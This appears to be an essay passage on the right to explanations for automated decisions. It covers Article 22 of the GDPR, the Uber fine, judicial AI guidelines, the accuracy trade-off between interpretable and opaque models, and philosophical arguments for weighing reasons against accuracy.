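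Companies cannot get round this rule by splitting the work between them. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, describes the CJEU's 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. The court held that a score itself counts as an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it in agreeing to or ending a contract. This partly answers the worry about the clerk who refuses everyone below the cut-off and looks for a reason afterwards, because his approval may not make the decision a human one if he adds nothing to the score.

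The largest penalty so far under Article 22 concerned a system that was not especially hard to understand. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for incidents between 2018 and 2022. More than 170 drivers had complained through a French human rights association. The French regulator, the CNIL, worked with the Dutch authority because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands. Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber's software had suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, for example for taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare. The authority also found that computers had permanently removed some drivers with low customer ratings.

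According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority treated the blocking of Uber drivers' accounts as automated decisions because no human had taken part in them. The decisions seriously affected the drivers because they couldn't earn anything on the platform with a blocked account. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, told the press that the drivers had lost their income "from one moment to the next". The authority also faulted Uber for not informing them adequately.

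Uber disputes much of this. It says that it never automated permanent removals, that suspensions were usually brief, and that its policies provided for human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. It also considers the fine disproportionate because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. It has appealed, so a court may still reduce or cancel the fine.

The central issue was whether a person was involved in the decision, rather than whether anyone could explain it. A driver can easily understand a rule that removes anyone whose average rating stays below a certain number, but on the authority's view of Article 22, a company that used this rule without any human involvement would still have needed one of the exceptions. A written summary of the rule would therefore not have made Uber compliant. Article 22 limits AI that decides alone and allows AI that helps a person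 to decide, so it doesn't force anyone to use interpretable models. It can also be satisfied without much explanation. If Uber had employed someone to investigate each suspected fraud and reach their own conclusion, the decision would have been human even if nobody could say why the software had flagged the driver, although Uber would still have had to keep its drivers properly informed.

The United Kingdom has made it easier to automate decisions since leaving the EU. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), an English law firm's commentary, explains that under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 a company can justify automated decisions by its own legitimate interests, which the GDPR does not allow. The company must tell people about the decisions, let them contest the results, and give them a way to get a human review. The firm warns that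 Uber's process might also have been unlawful in Britain.

The British rules thus allow an inscrutable system to make a decision that a person reviews later. A company can provide the information in writing, and the reviewer need not understand the system, but he must be able to reach a decision himself. For a welfare claim, he could do this by reading the file from the beginning, though it would be slow. If a fraud score is based on thousands of faint patterns, he might find nothing in the file to review, and could then only confirm or ignore the score.

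### Judges who may not delegate

Rules for courts are stricter about who decides, since a judge's authority is personal. In October 2024 the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees Canada's federally appointed judges, issued guidelines on AI. Their central rule, as quoted in a summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, is that "no judge is permitted to delegate decision-making authority" to a law clerk, an assistant or a computer program, whatever its capabilities. Judges may delegate tasks such as proofreading and dictation.

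The guidelines also call for any AI tool that courts use to give understandable explanations of its output, and they compare this to a judge's duty to give reasons. Read strictly, this would bar courts from using systems that people cannot understand, even as assistants. But the guidelines do not settle whether a language model's clear but possibly inaccurate explanation of its output meets the standard. They are advisory, though a court could adopt parts of them into the common law.

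Canadian government departments have more freedom. A federal directive, updated in June 2025, lets them automate decisions if they give notice beforehand, publish an explanation of how the tool works and give each person a meaningful explanation of how and why they reached the decision. A department could largely meet these duties in writing, if it had the necessary information. The directive does not have the force of law, but a judge could treat failure to follow it as a sign that a decision was unreasonable.

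A South African judge has gone further and suggested that a judgment written by a machine would be unconstitutional. The case, *FJL v TGO*, decided in July 2026, concerned two children whose father wanted to move them from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge had ruled that they should stay at the private school while the father appealed, and three judges upheld that ruling. One of them, Ingrid Opperman, also noticed 11 errors in the acting judge's judgment, including wrong citations, inaccurate quotations and a reference to a case that does not exist.

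She thought AI was the most plausible explanation, at least for the invented case, according to ITWeb, a South African technology news site, but she made no finding that anyone had used it. She sent her judgment to the body that regulates lawyers to consider whether the acting judge had committed misconduct. In her view, if a machine had been the real decision-maker, that would breach section 34 of the constitution, which guarantees a fair public hearing before a court. She said a judgment must express the judge's own considered view and not "the output of a process that lacks transparency".

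Opperman objected that the parties cannot see how an opaque process reached its conclusion, a problem that an interpretable model would solve. She also objected that judicial authority "must remain human", which applies to any model, however simple. Her remarks carry less weight than a ruling would, because the result did not depend on them and nobody had established the facts. The ITWeb article, by a lawyer, mentions a firmer precedent from Canada, where the Quebec Superior Court reportedly set aside an arbitrator's award because the invented authorities he cited showed that he had in effect left the decision to an AI tool.

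None of this stops judges from using AI to search for cases, summarise documents or perhaps help with a draft. The lawyer recalls that, as a trainee, he prepared the first draft of an arbitrator's award. The losing side complained that the arbitrator had delegated his job, but South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the complaint because the parties had agreed to the assistance. The test was whether the arbitrator had exercised his own judgement. The same test suits AI, but it is hard for outsiders to apply. The acting judge's errors were discovered because one of the cases did not exist. If a judge took the outcome from a language model and then wrote careful reasons for it, citing real cases, the parties would have no such clue.

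## How much accuracy is lost by using only models people can understand

A ban on systems people cannot understand would be easier to accept if interpretable models made no more mistakes than other models. The accuracy lost by using an explainable procedure is the number of extra wrong decisions it makes compared with the most accurate one. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that for many consequential decisions no accuracy is lost.

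Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made this claim mainly about tabular data, which has one row per person and one column per meaningful item, such as age or income. She wrote that once an analyst has prepared the data properly, neural networks and other complex methods often do no better than a short list of rules or a logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors. In her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and credit, she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box.

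One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, the secret risk program that Lazar criticises, which uses more than 130 factors. A method called CORELS, applied to data from Broward County, Florida, produced a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everybody else. Rudin reports that its rates of false alarms and missed cases are similar to those of COMPAS.

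That makes COMPAS look like poor value, but it doesn't show that three rules can match the best machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin even thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is better evidence for her claim. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team instead built an interpretable model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

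### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

Rudin's explanation is that a limited number of past cases is rarely enough to identify one best model. Suppose the welfare agency has records of 20,000 old claims, and its best model gets 84 per cent of them right. Many other models, which combine the facts in different ways, might get between 83 and 84 per cent right, and the agency cannot tell from the records which model will do best next year. Researchers call the models within a chosen margin of the best one the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough for people to understand.

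Rudin suspects that large sets are common because very different algorithms often do about equally well on the same data. This evidence is indirect, and it doesn't guarantee a simple model in any given case or show the agency how to find one. She says that checking every possible list of rules could take a laptop until the end of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS skips most of the search and solved the Florida problem in under a minute, but many organisations have no analysts trained to build such models.

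Older research mostly supported her view. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand had shown more than 15 years earlier that simple models often achieve over 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. Buijsman's *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) cites four later studies, including one by Bell and colleagues (2022), that found no clear tendency for more explainable models to be less accurate.

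### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Since then, tabular foundation models have emerged as a new rival. These are neural networks trained in advance, usually on a vast number of artificial tables. Given a new table with some of the answers filled in, they predict the others without further training.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these with eight other models on how well they identify people who have had a heart attack, using 442,067 people's answers to an American health survey. It measures success by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen person who has had a heart attack higher than a randomly chosen person who has not. Guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

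The best opaque model, a foundation model called TabICL, scored 0.8440. An explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each factor and for some pairs of factors, scored 0.8430, and logistic regression scored 0.8405. The choice of factors mattered much more than the choice of model. Two survey items, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, had raised every model's score by about 0.05, but they are useless for screening because people get them after their heart trouble has been found.

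The boosting machine did equally well in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), which compared six methods on 40 datasets. It had the highest average AUROC, 0.9188, just ahead of two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. One of those two narrowly led on the 24 real-world datasets. More compact models, with 14 to 28 times fewer parts to explain, scored up to 1.4 points lower on a 100-point scale.

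How much accuracy is lost depends on who has to understand the model. A welfare adviser with a laptop could read dozens of curves and tell the claimant which ones counted against her. The claimant could not add up the curves by hand, as she can with ten questions, but a ten-question score may be less accurate.

*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating, gives less favourable results for interpretable models. Averaged over many datasets, the error of the best method for each dataset was 14.4 per cent lower than that of the explainable boosting machine and 30.6 per cent lower than that of linear models such as logistic regression. It was also 6.4 per cent lower than that of the top-ranked method, a neural network, because no method was best on every dataset.

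*TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that the benchmark uses AUROC for yes-or-no questions, so the error behind these percentages is roughly the distance from a perfect ranking, not the share of wrong decisions. If the boosting machine fell short by 0.10 on some dataset, a typical best method would fall short by about 0.086. Many of the claimants the two methods ranked differently would still be on the same side of the cut-off.

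Foundation models have probably widened the gap. *TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for using them, reports that they are typically two to four percentage points more accurate than good tree-based methods. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), one of them averaged 0.854 over 49 datasets, against 0.828 for a leading tree-based method. The field is also advancing quickly. The new foundation model in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ranked only 11th of 99 methods overall on TabArena's leaderboard, and its largest gains were in predicting quantities rather than in sorting cases into classes.

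If the boosting machine is about as accurate as the tree-based methods, and foundation models beat those methods by two to four percentage points, then using interpretable models may now mean 200 to 400 extra mistakes per 10,000 decisions on some datasets and almost none on others, such as the heart survey. The two-to-four-point estimate comes from people with a software library to promote, so it may be too high.

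*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the last step of a foundation model with a weighted average of results from past cases, to make the model easier to understand. The modified model did about as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. An agency using it could tell a claimant which earlier claimants' results determined hers and how much each counted. She would still not know why the network treated those people as similar to her, which is probably what she would want to dispute.

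An agency also has no general rule for choosing an interpretable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no classification, it found no stable ranking, and the measurable features of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best on it, so an agency has to try several on its own records. Rudin's more modest policy proposal fits this situation well. She would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. Her stricter proposal would forbid the black box if an interpretable model performed equally well.

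### Text, images and open-ended judgement

According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), the usual interpretable methods do worse than neural networks when the outcome depends on many factors interacting at once, or when the data are plentiful but have no well-defined columns. Photographs and consultants' letters have no such columns, because no single pixel in a photograph means anything on its own and the meaning of each word in a letter depends on the words around it.

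Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains with images, but she thinks researchers can build some interpretability into the networks themselves. For example, one network classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. It labels a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows it was trained on. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the original networks they were adapted from. Later, in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she and her co-authors claimed that interpretable models could solve even the most difficult computer-vision benchmarks.

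Calling such a network "interpretable" uses the word loosely. A birdwatcher can see which feathers the network matched, but nobody can follow the criteria it learned for what counts as a match.

Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, are more explicit about what stays hidden. They too worked with bird photographs. One network turned each photograph into features that people have words for, and a decision tree then named the species after asking at most eight questions about them. The tree passed photographs it could not handle well to a black box. The combination matched the accuracy of a standard system whose final stage is a neural network with 60,000 settings. The tree explained 57 per cent of the results, and the black box settled the other 43 per cent. Even for the 57 per cent, a reader learns which features the tree used but not how the first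 network found them in the photograph.

The disability claim has the same difficulty. The claimant's points score looks like a table with ten columns, but somebody first has to read the medical letters and decide whether she can walk fifty metres. If a language model does that, she can check the addition and still not know why she got no points for walking. Comparisons of accuracy on ready-made tables therefore leave out much of the work in a benefit decision, which is done before the table exists.

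Partly interpretable systems can also reduce the loss of accuracy on tabular data. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (2026) studied the allocation of kidneys from deceased donors. Interpretable rules decided 93.5 per cent of cases, at an average decision cost 9.1 per cent higher than that of a black box alone. Where two interpretable models both supported the decision, the cost rose by only 4.8 per cent. Cases that only one of them supported made up 14.2 per cent of the total but about two-thirds of the extra cost.

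A welfare agency could copy this arrangement and explain most of its decisions with little loss of accuracy. But the claimants left without reasons would be those with unusual or borderline files, who probably have the most to argue about. Under the numbered argument, each of them is owed reasons, so the agency would have to accept the extra mistakes that an understandable model makes on their files or give those files to a person.

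A human decision-maker may face the same choice between accuracy and reasons that others can check. Cordasco and Véliz argued this in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, against the view that people's interest in self-advocacy gives them a general right to explanations. An explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is reliable, meaning it tracks the truth about the decision, and verifiable, meaning others can check it. Cordasco and Véliz argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy when the decision-maker has to discover the criteria instead of applying ones fixed in advance.

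A committee hiring someone to lead a new research group could fix its criteria beforehand, say ten publications and five years of management, and any rejected candidate could check the result. But it would then have to turn down a brilliant applicant with four publications. If it lets its idea of a good leader develop as it meets the candidates, it may choose better, but it will struggle to give reasons that an outsider can verify. Cordasco and Véliz find a similar trade-off in AI systems. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation, because demanding full explanations would systematically make decisions worse. They accept that legality, fairness or trust can justify such a demand in particular cases.

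The argument is plausible for decisions about research leaders, but less so for decisions about benefits. Parliament or an agency can stipulate what counts as being unable to work, and it usually has to, since claimants need to know the rules. Vredenburgh's case for the right, which rests on self-advocacy, is strongest in these decisions. The conflict is also a matter of degree, since an agency may publish the criteria and still need discretion for a claimant whose illness the drafters did not foresee.

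### An accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions

An agency would lose more accuracy by refusing to use AI at all than by insisting on interpretable models, at least if people are poor at the task. Bail is a much-discussed example. In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from New York City records that judges guided by an algorithm's ranking of risk could have jailed fewer defendants without any increase in crime. But the researchers had to infer how the jailed defendants would have behaved from the behavior of defendants whom other judges had released. Judges may also have considered things that the algorithm was not built to predict.

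Other experiments avoid the problem of missing outcomes because the researchers know every right answer. Buijsman describes one by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. On their own, people were right 55.5 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance, while the AI system was right 86 per cent of the time. On this task, unaided people would therefore make about 30 more mistakes than the AI system in every hundred decisions.

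Giving people the system's answers did not help. Those who saw its answer and could change their minds were right 53.9 per cent of the time, although the researchers paid them for correct answers. When the system disagreed with them, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time.

People can also rely on a system too much. In a study by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate chose worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate. The recruiters with the more accurate system also spent less time on each candidate and clicked on less of the material. Similarly, in a study of 758 management consultants, some used GPT-4, a language model, on a business problem for which it lacked some of the context. Their answers were 23 per cent worse than those of consultants who worked without it.

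None of this shows that an inscrutable system leads to worse decisions than an interpretable one would. Buijsman notes that when researchers add the usual explanations, such as lists of important factors, people's decisions improve little or not at all. He thinks this is probably because the explanations don't make people understand the system. In a few studies, explanations designed to make answers easy to check did reduce over-reliance. In an experiment by Spatola, people who solved puzzles with a chatbot relied on it more if they saw only its answers than if they also saw explanations, and those who saw only answers kept relying on it when the answers got worse.

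Interpretable models may have a practical advantage when a person has to consider something the model omits. Rudin points out that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and that many judges may not know this. A judge who could see the model's rules would know to take that seriousness into account. Errors are also more likely on long questionnaires. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain a mistake. Such mistakes have changed the outcome of some bail decisions.

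If an agency let the network decide alone, it would avoid both stubborn and lazy users, and its first decisions would be as accurate as the network. But European law often forbids this for serious matters, and first decisions are not always final.

### Counting errors in the benefit example

In an invented example, the welfare agency has 10,000 claims, and an exhaustive audit later establishes who was entitled to the benefit. Clerks working alone would get 2,500 claims wrong, the points score 1,800 and the opaque network 1,600. Counting only first decisions, the points score makes 200 more errors than the network, and the clerks make 900 more. The agency can therefore avoid 700 of those 900 extra errors without using a system that people cannot understand.

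Suppose three-quarters of the mistakes, whatever their source, are wrong refusals and the rest are wrong awards, which no claimant will challenge. Suppose also that claimants who learn the reasons, such as where they lost points, get 40 per cent of the wrong refusals corrected on appeal. Those who learn only that the network's figure was too low would get 10 per cent corrected.

| Who decides | Wrong at first | Wrong refusals | Corrected on appeal | Still wrong |
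| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clerks, with reasons | 2,500 | 1,875 | 750 | 1,750 |
| Points score, with reasons | 1,800 | 1,350 | 540 | 1,260 |
| Opaque network, without reasons | 1,600 | 1,200 | 120 | 1,480 |

The points score now leaves 220 fewer mistakes than the network, although it began with 200 more. If appeals correct a share *r* of the score's wrong refusals and a share *q* of the network's, the score ends up ahead whenever

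1,350*r* − 1,200*q* > 200

If *q* is 10 per cent, *r* has to exceed about 24 per cent. That threshold seems low, but a real agency might not exceed it, because many people never appeal, whatever is in their letter.

The network's 10 per cent could also be too low. A tribunal might ignore the network's figure and read every disputed file from the beginning, and a claimant would then need to know only that she had lost. With *r* at 40 per cent, the network is ahead again once appeals correct more than about 28 per cent of its wrong refusals. But Buijsman argues that people can achieve only so much without reasons. A claimant who knows which data the agency used can point out that a letter is missing or out of date, but if the system had the right facts and weighed them wrongly, she has nothing to argue against.

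Giving reasons could also create new mistakes. If 250 people learned from the published score which answers earn points and got the benefit by exaggerating, the advantage of 220 would vanish. Rudin replies to such worries that people can game a score only if its designers did a poor job. Raising a credit score, for example, should mean becoming a better borrower. Her argument holds for paying off debts but is weaker for a question about walking fifty metres, because a claimant can change her answer without changing how far she can walk.

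The table leaves out mistakes that the agency corrects for everyone at once. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. Her team could read the models, which let them find faults in the data and false assumptions about where the data had come from. After those corrections, the most accurate models were simple. If 300 of the points score's mistakes came from marking down letters from one hospital, a few successful appeals might be enough for the agency to see the pattern and change the rule. The same mistake would be harder to find in the network.

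## Weighing accuracy against legitimacy

Suppose that appeals corrected no mistakes in the benefit example. The agency could then prevent 200 mistakes in every 10,000 claims by using the network instead of the points score, but it could not give claimants reasons. Whether it may use the network depends on what kind of right claimants have to reasons.

### Three ways to weigh a reason

Reasons could be one good among others, like a quick decision. The agency would then compare what claimants lose by not getting reasons with what they gain from fewer mistakes. Call the fall in the error rate *d*, the harm of an average mistake *h* and the value of a reason to an average claimant *v*. With *n* claimants, the network prevents *dn* mistakes, and so a total harm of *dnh*, but it costs people reasons worth *nv* altogether. The number of claimants cancels out, and the agency should choose the network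 when

*d* > *v* / *h*

In the benefit example *d* is 0.02, so the network is the better choice if a reason is worth less than a fiftieth of the harm of a mistake. If an average mistake does £6,000 of harm, a reason has to be worth more than £120 to justify using the points score. If only unsuccessful claimants need a reason, and half of all claimants are unsuccessful, that figure rises to £240.

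Reasons are valuable partly because they help people get mistakes corrected, but if the agency has already allowed for appeals in *d*, it can't count that benefit again in *v*. The remaining benefits, such as being able to plan or living under officials whom the public can check, are harder to quantify. A single figure for harm also hides the difference between a wrong award, which costs taxpayers money, and a wrong refusal, which may leave someone unable to pay her rent.

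The duty to give reasons could instead work more like a promise. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch may break the promise to drive an injured stranger to hospital, but not because something slightly more enjoyable has come up. On this view, the agency owes people reasons unless the gain from withholding them passes some high threshold. On a stricter view, no gain justifies withholding reasons, just as a court may not convict a defendant without hearing him, however sure it is of his guilt.

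The table shows what the agency would use under each view, assuming that giving a reason is worth a hundredth as much as avoiding a mistake and that the threshold is ten percentage points.

| Fall in error rate | One good among others | Threshold | Constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | Points score | Points score | Points score |
| 0.02 | Network | Points score | Points score |
| 0.15 | Network | Network | Points score |

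Defenders of the threshold and the constraint object that the break-even test adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. The 200 mistakes avoided are a net figure. The network might correct 500 of the points score's mistakes and make 300 new ones, and the gains to strangers do not justify the mistake to any of the 300. If the points score were used instead, the 500 could make the same complaint, but they would at least know why the decision went against them.

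They also object to letting the agency apply the test, because an agency that saves money by automating would then choose the values of *v* and *h*. Lazar would add that an agency that cannot explain its decisions lacks the authority to weigh anything on a claimant's behalf.

The threshold also has problems, because someone has to decide how high it is and what it measures. A gain of two percentage points means 200 fewer mistakes in a town with 10,000 claims and 20,000 fewer in a country with a million. If the threshold is a number of mistakes, a national agency could withhold reasons when a town could not, although each claimant's risk is the same. If it is a rate, a two-point gain may fall below it even when that gain would prevent 20,000 wrong decisions.

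The constraint would be even harder to accept if the network made no mistakes at all. The agency would still have to use the points score and wrongly refuse 1,350 people, so that it could give everyone reasons. That trade-off seems bad for disability benefit, and worse for deciding who needs an urgent operation. An absolute constraint may be right for some kinds of decision, but it is implausible as a rule for all consequential ones.

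### Judging a procedure by its results

Some philosophers think reliability is what matters. Buijsman connects their view with John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, which Rawls illustrated with the criminal trial. Whether a defendant is guilty doesn't depend on the verdict, and no trial procedure reaches the right verdict every time. A procedure is just if it reaches the right verdict often enough, and even a mistaken verdict is justified if the court followed that procedure consistently. By the same reasoning, if an accurate network wrongly refuses a claimant, the claimant has no complaint as long as the agency treated everyone's file the same way.

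However, "often enough" does not mean "as often as possible". To convict fewer innocent people, courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which leads them to acquit more guilty people and may increase their total number of mistakes. Buijsman also cites Meyerson and Mackenzie, who hold that defendants must have a chance to be heard and to present evidence even if the court could reach the right result without it. Trials therefore provide rather weak support for the idea that the most accurate procedure is always the just one.

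Reliability can also mean more than a good test score. Buijsman reads Durán and Jongsma as requiring that a system's output be a sound indicator of what the decision is about. On this reading, they would reject a program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces even if it did well in tests, because experts know that face shape does not indicate criminality. This requirement is easy to apply to a program that uses only faces, but when a network processes a whole benefit file, the agency first has to find out which information affects the output.

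In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu argue that people can trust a reliable system without understanding it, provided somebody can give good moral reasons for what it does. They compare this to an appeal court, which considers whether the reasons in the trial judge's opinion are sound without trying to discover what really moved her. They also point out that understanding a system can undermine trust in it. If a simple, public and otherwise fair method for ranking transplant patients marked down anyone who drove a red sports car, people would trust it less once they understood it.

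In Babic, Cohen and Savulescu's main example, an algorithm ranks 100 patients waiting for kidneys. The 50 White patients, who are in their fifties and in poor health, get the first 50 places, and the 50 Black patients, who are in their twenties and in good health, get the rest. Tom, a Black patient, is 57th. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify Tom's place, and nobody has to look inside the algorithm to see that something may be wrong.

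The case shows that people can sometimes spot an injustice from results alone, but not that Tom can do without an explanation. A rule that put the sickest patients first would produce exactly this queue, and many people would defend that rule. A hospital could therefore offer it to Tom as a justification, whatever the algorithm had actually responded to. Even if the algorithm had been penalising something correlated with race, the rule would still match this queue, and Tom would have no reason to doubt the justification until a later queue did not put the sickest first.

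Babic, Cohen and Savulescu also consider a version in which the hospital draws the places by lot. They think a lottery is normally the wrong way to allocate organs, but somebody could defend its result as the outcome of a neutral process. The queue is the same in both versions, so Tom needs to know its cause before he can judge the justification. He would also have good reason to doubt the lottery, since a fair draw would put all 50 White patients first only about once in 10²⁹ attempts.

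They come close to conceding the point in another example, in which a hospital treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak. If the hospital refuses treatment to Black patients far more often, the policy may still be sound because the White patients really are sicker, or it may be failing because doctors miss illness in Black patients. Someone has to find out which. The hospital could do this by re-examining a sample of patients, without understanding any algorithm, so the requirement is weaker than a right to reasons. But it still requires some knowledge of causes, which a justification of the results does not provide.

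### Explaining the decision and not the system

Buijsman takes a middle position. He thinks people must be able to explain the decision, but not necessarily every system that contributed to it. An opaque system may therefore help as long as its output is not the decision itself or close to it.

One of his examples is a system for patients who may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It suggests possibilities for doctors to consider and tests that would reduce their uncertainty, rather than estimating whether the patient has sepsis. The doctors then explain their diagnosis by the test results. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined each scan separately, and a woman had further tests if either raised a concern. This was more efficient than the usual two radiologists and found more cancers. In his third example, a health insurer lets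 software pay claims that score above a cut-off. An employee judges all the others without the software's help, so a person can explain every rejection.

The welfare agency could copy the insurer. Its network would award the benefit in clear cases, and clerks would decide the rest without seeing the network's figure. Nobody would then lose the benefit because of a system that no one can explain. The agency still could not tell a claimant why her file had gone to the slow queue, but that is a much smaller grievance than an unexplained refusal.

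This works less well when the AI is better than the person. Suppose the agency's clerks, who get 2,500 claims wrong, disagree with the network on 2,900 of the 10,000 claims. Each claim has a yes-or-no answer, so one side is right in every disagreement, the network on 1,900 claims and the clerks on 1,000. If the clerks could tell which 1,000 those were and accepted the network's answer on the rest, only the 600 mistakes that both sides make would remain. If they always kept to their own view, they would still make 2,500.

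Buijsman's arrangement is therefore easy to defend if people know things that the system does not and can tell when they matter, as an examining doctor often can. If the clerk has nothing to add, every claim that the agency gives him for the sake of an explanation is more likely to be decided wrongly. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results, even after allowing for the difficulties people have in working with it, there is no argument from results against using it. He would then have to rely on people's interest in shaping their own lives, having a voice and being under legitimate authority. He thinks these interests are a strong reason to look for other arrangements but don't justify a ban, and he does not say how large a gain would outweigh them.

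### Whether to close some decisions to AI

The case for keeping AI out is strongest for punishment. Whether a defendant committed a burglary is a question of fact, but no later event will reveal whether he deserved two years in prison or three. Software could be trained to match the sentences that judges have passed, but its success would show agreement with judges, not accuracy. Without an error rate, the break-even test cannot be applied. Punishing someone also means blaming them, and a person who blames another should be able to say what for.

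Diagnosis is very different because further tests or the course of the illness often show whether the doctor was right, the patient can usually decline treatment, and a missed cancer may kill her. London, whom Buijsman quotes, argues that putting explanations before accuracy can harm patients whose diseases go undiagnosed. Chan replies that treating patients with respect requires doctors to explain diagnoses and recommendations. Even when the diagnosis came from an opaque system, a doctor can meet much of this demand by explaining the evidence that confirmed it and the treatments available. Sometimes an explanation would not address the main problem. For example, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu mention a Stanford program that predicts whether a patient will die within three to twelve months, and the difficult question there is whether to tell her the prediction.

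The allocation of scarce goods falls in between, because it combines factual questions with moral ones. An opaque system might best predict how long a kidney would last in a particular patient, but whether a younger patient who would gain more years should go ahead of a sicker one is a moral question. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu note that people may agree on which considerations count without knowing how to combine them, as when a law school wants the mix of college grades and test scores that best picks out talented students. Software can work out that mix because the school can later see who did well. No outcome data can settle how much a patient's need should count against the years she would gain. A public body could decide that and publish the answer, and leave the survival estimates to the opaque system.

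Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, propose a general limit that they call the non-delegable core. They argue that no government should hand an algorithm any decision that determines fundamental rights, uses coercive power, has irreversible consequences or requires moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. In their view, a person must take part in making these decisions, not merely supervise or review them afterwards.

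They reason that, however good the algorithm's decisions are, someone must bear responsibility for governing, and this must be a person or institution that others can sanction, remove or overrule. They also see a paradox. The better a system performs, the harder it is for officials to question it and the more tempting it is to defer to it, so they lose control just when the system seems most trustworthy.

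They reject the objection that people already take responsibility by writing a system's rules, arguing that rules cannot settle the decisions in the core beforehand. Having a second AI system check the first doesn't help either, since nobody is answerable for the checker. They accept that algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and challenge, but reply that this improves the decisions without making anyone answerable for them.

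This argument is less secure than it looks. Engin and colleagues describe an older system in which a minister was personally responsible for every decision made under her authority, including thousands that she never saw. If she could answer for a clerk's decision that she never saw, it is not obvious why she could not answer for a neural network's. They might reply that the clerk was also responsible, but they would then need a separate argument that there must be a responsible person at every stage of a decision.

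The core also sets a different limit from a right to reasons. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, it depends on whether a person decides, so a judge who decided on a hunch could satisfy it. The core is very broad. Engin and colleagues count an individual welfare decision as an example, and many decisions about jobs, housing and health care require some moral judgement. Engin and colleagues leave others to draw the boundaries in particular fields. They say that a government fails the public when it declines to use a system that would materially improve people's lives, so they recognise that every extension of the core has a drawback.

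Sentencing meets all of their criteria except, perhaps, irreversibility. It is the best candidate for closure because it combines a demand for a responsible person with the lack of any measure of accuracy. Diagnosis is the weakest candidate because it often informs a choice that the patient makes herself, and because a rule that excluded the best system would lead to deaths.

### Public attitudes, and why they do not settle the matter

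Most people seem to want both accuracy and explanations, and to prefer accuracy if they have to choose. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants in the United States and Britain. In the first, people rated how important it was that an AI system be explainable even if it was accurate. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Whether the system decided or only recommended made no significant difference to the ratings, which fits Buijsman's worry about systems that advise on the same question people have to decide.

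The researchers then asked participants to place a slider between an AI system that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average people leaned towards accuracy, and they leaned further when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, the same conditions in which they had cared most about explanations. In the larger sample, of 1,344 Americans, the effects of stakes and scarcity were tiny. The instructions defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more appealing. Because the endpoints were so extreme, the slider cannot measure how much accuracy people would give up for reasons, so it yields no figure for *v*/*h*. Someone might well choose the accurate system here and still prefer a points score to a network that is two points more accurate.

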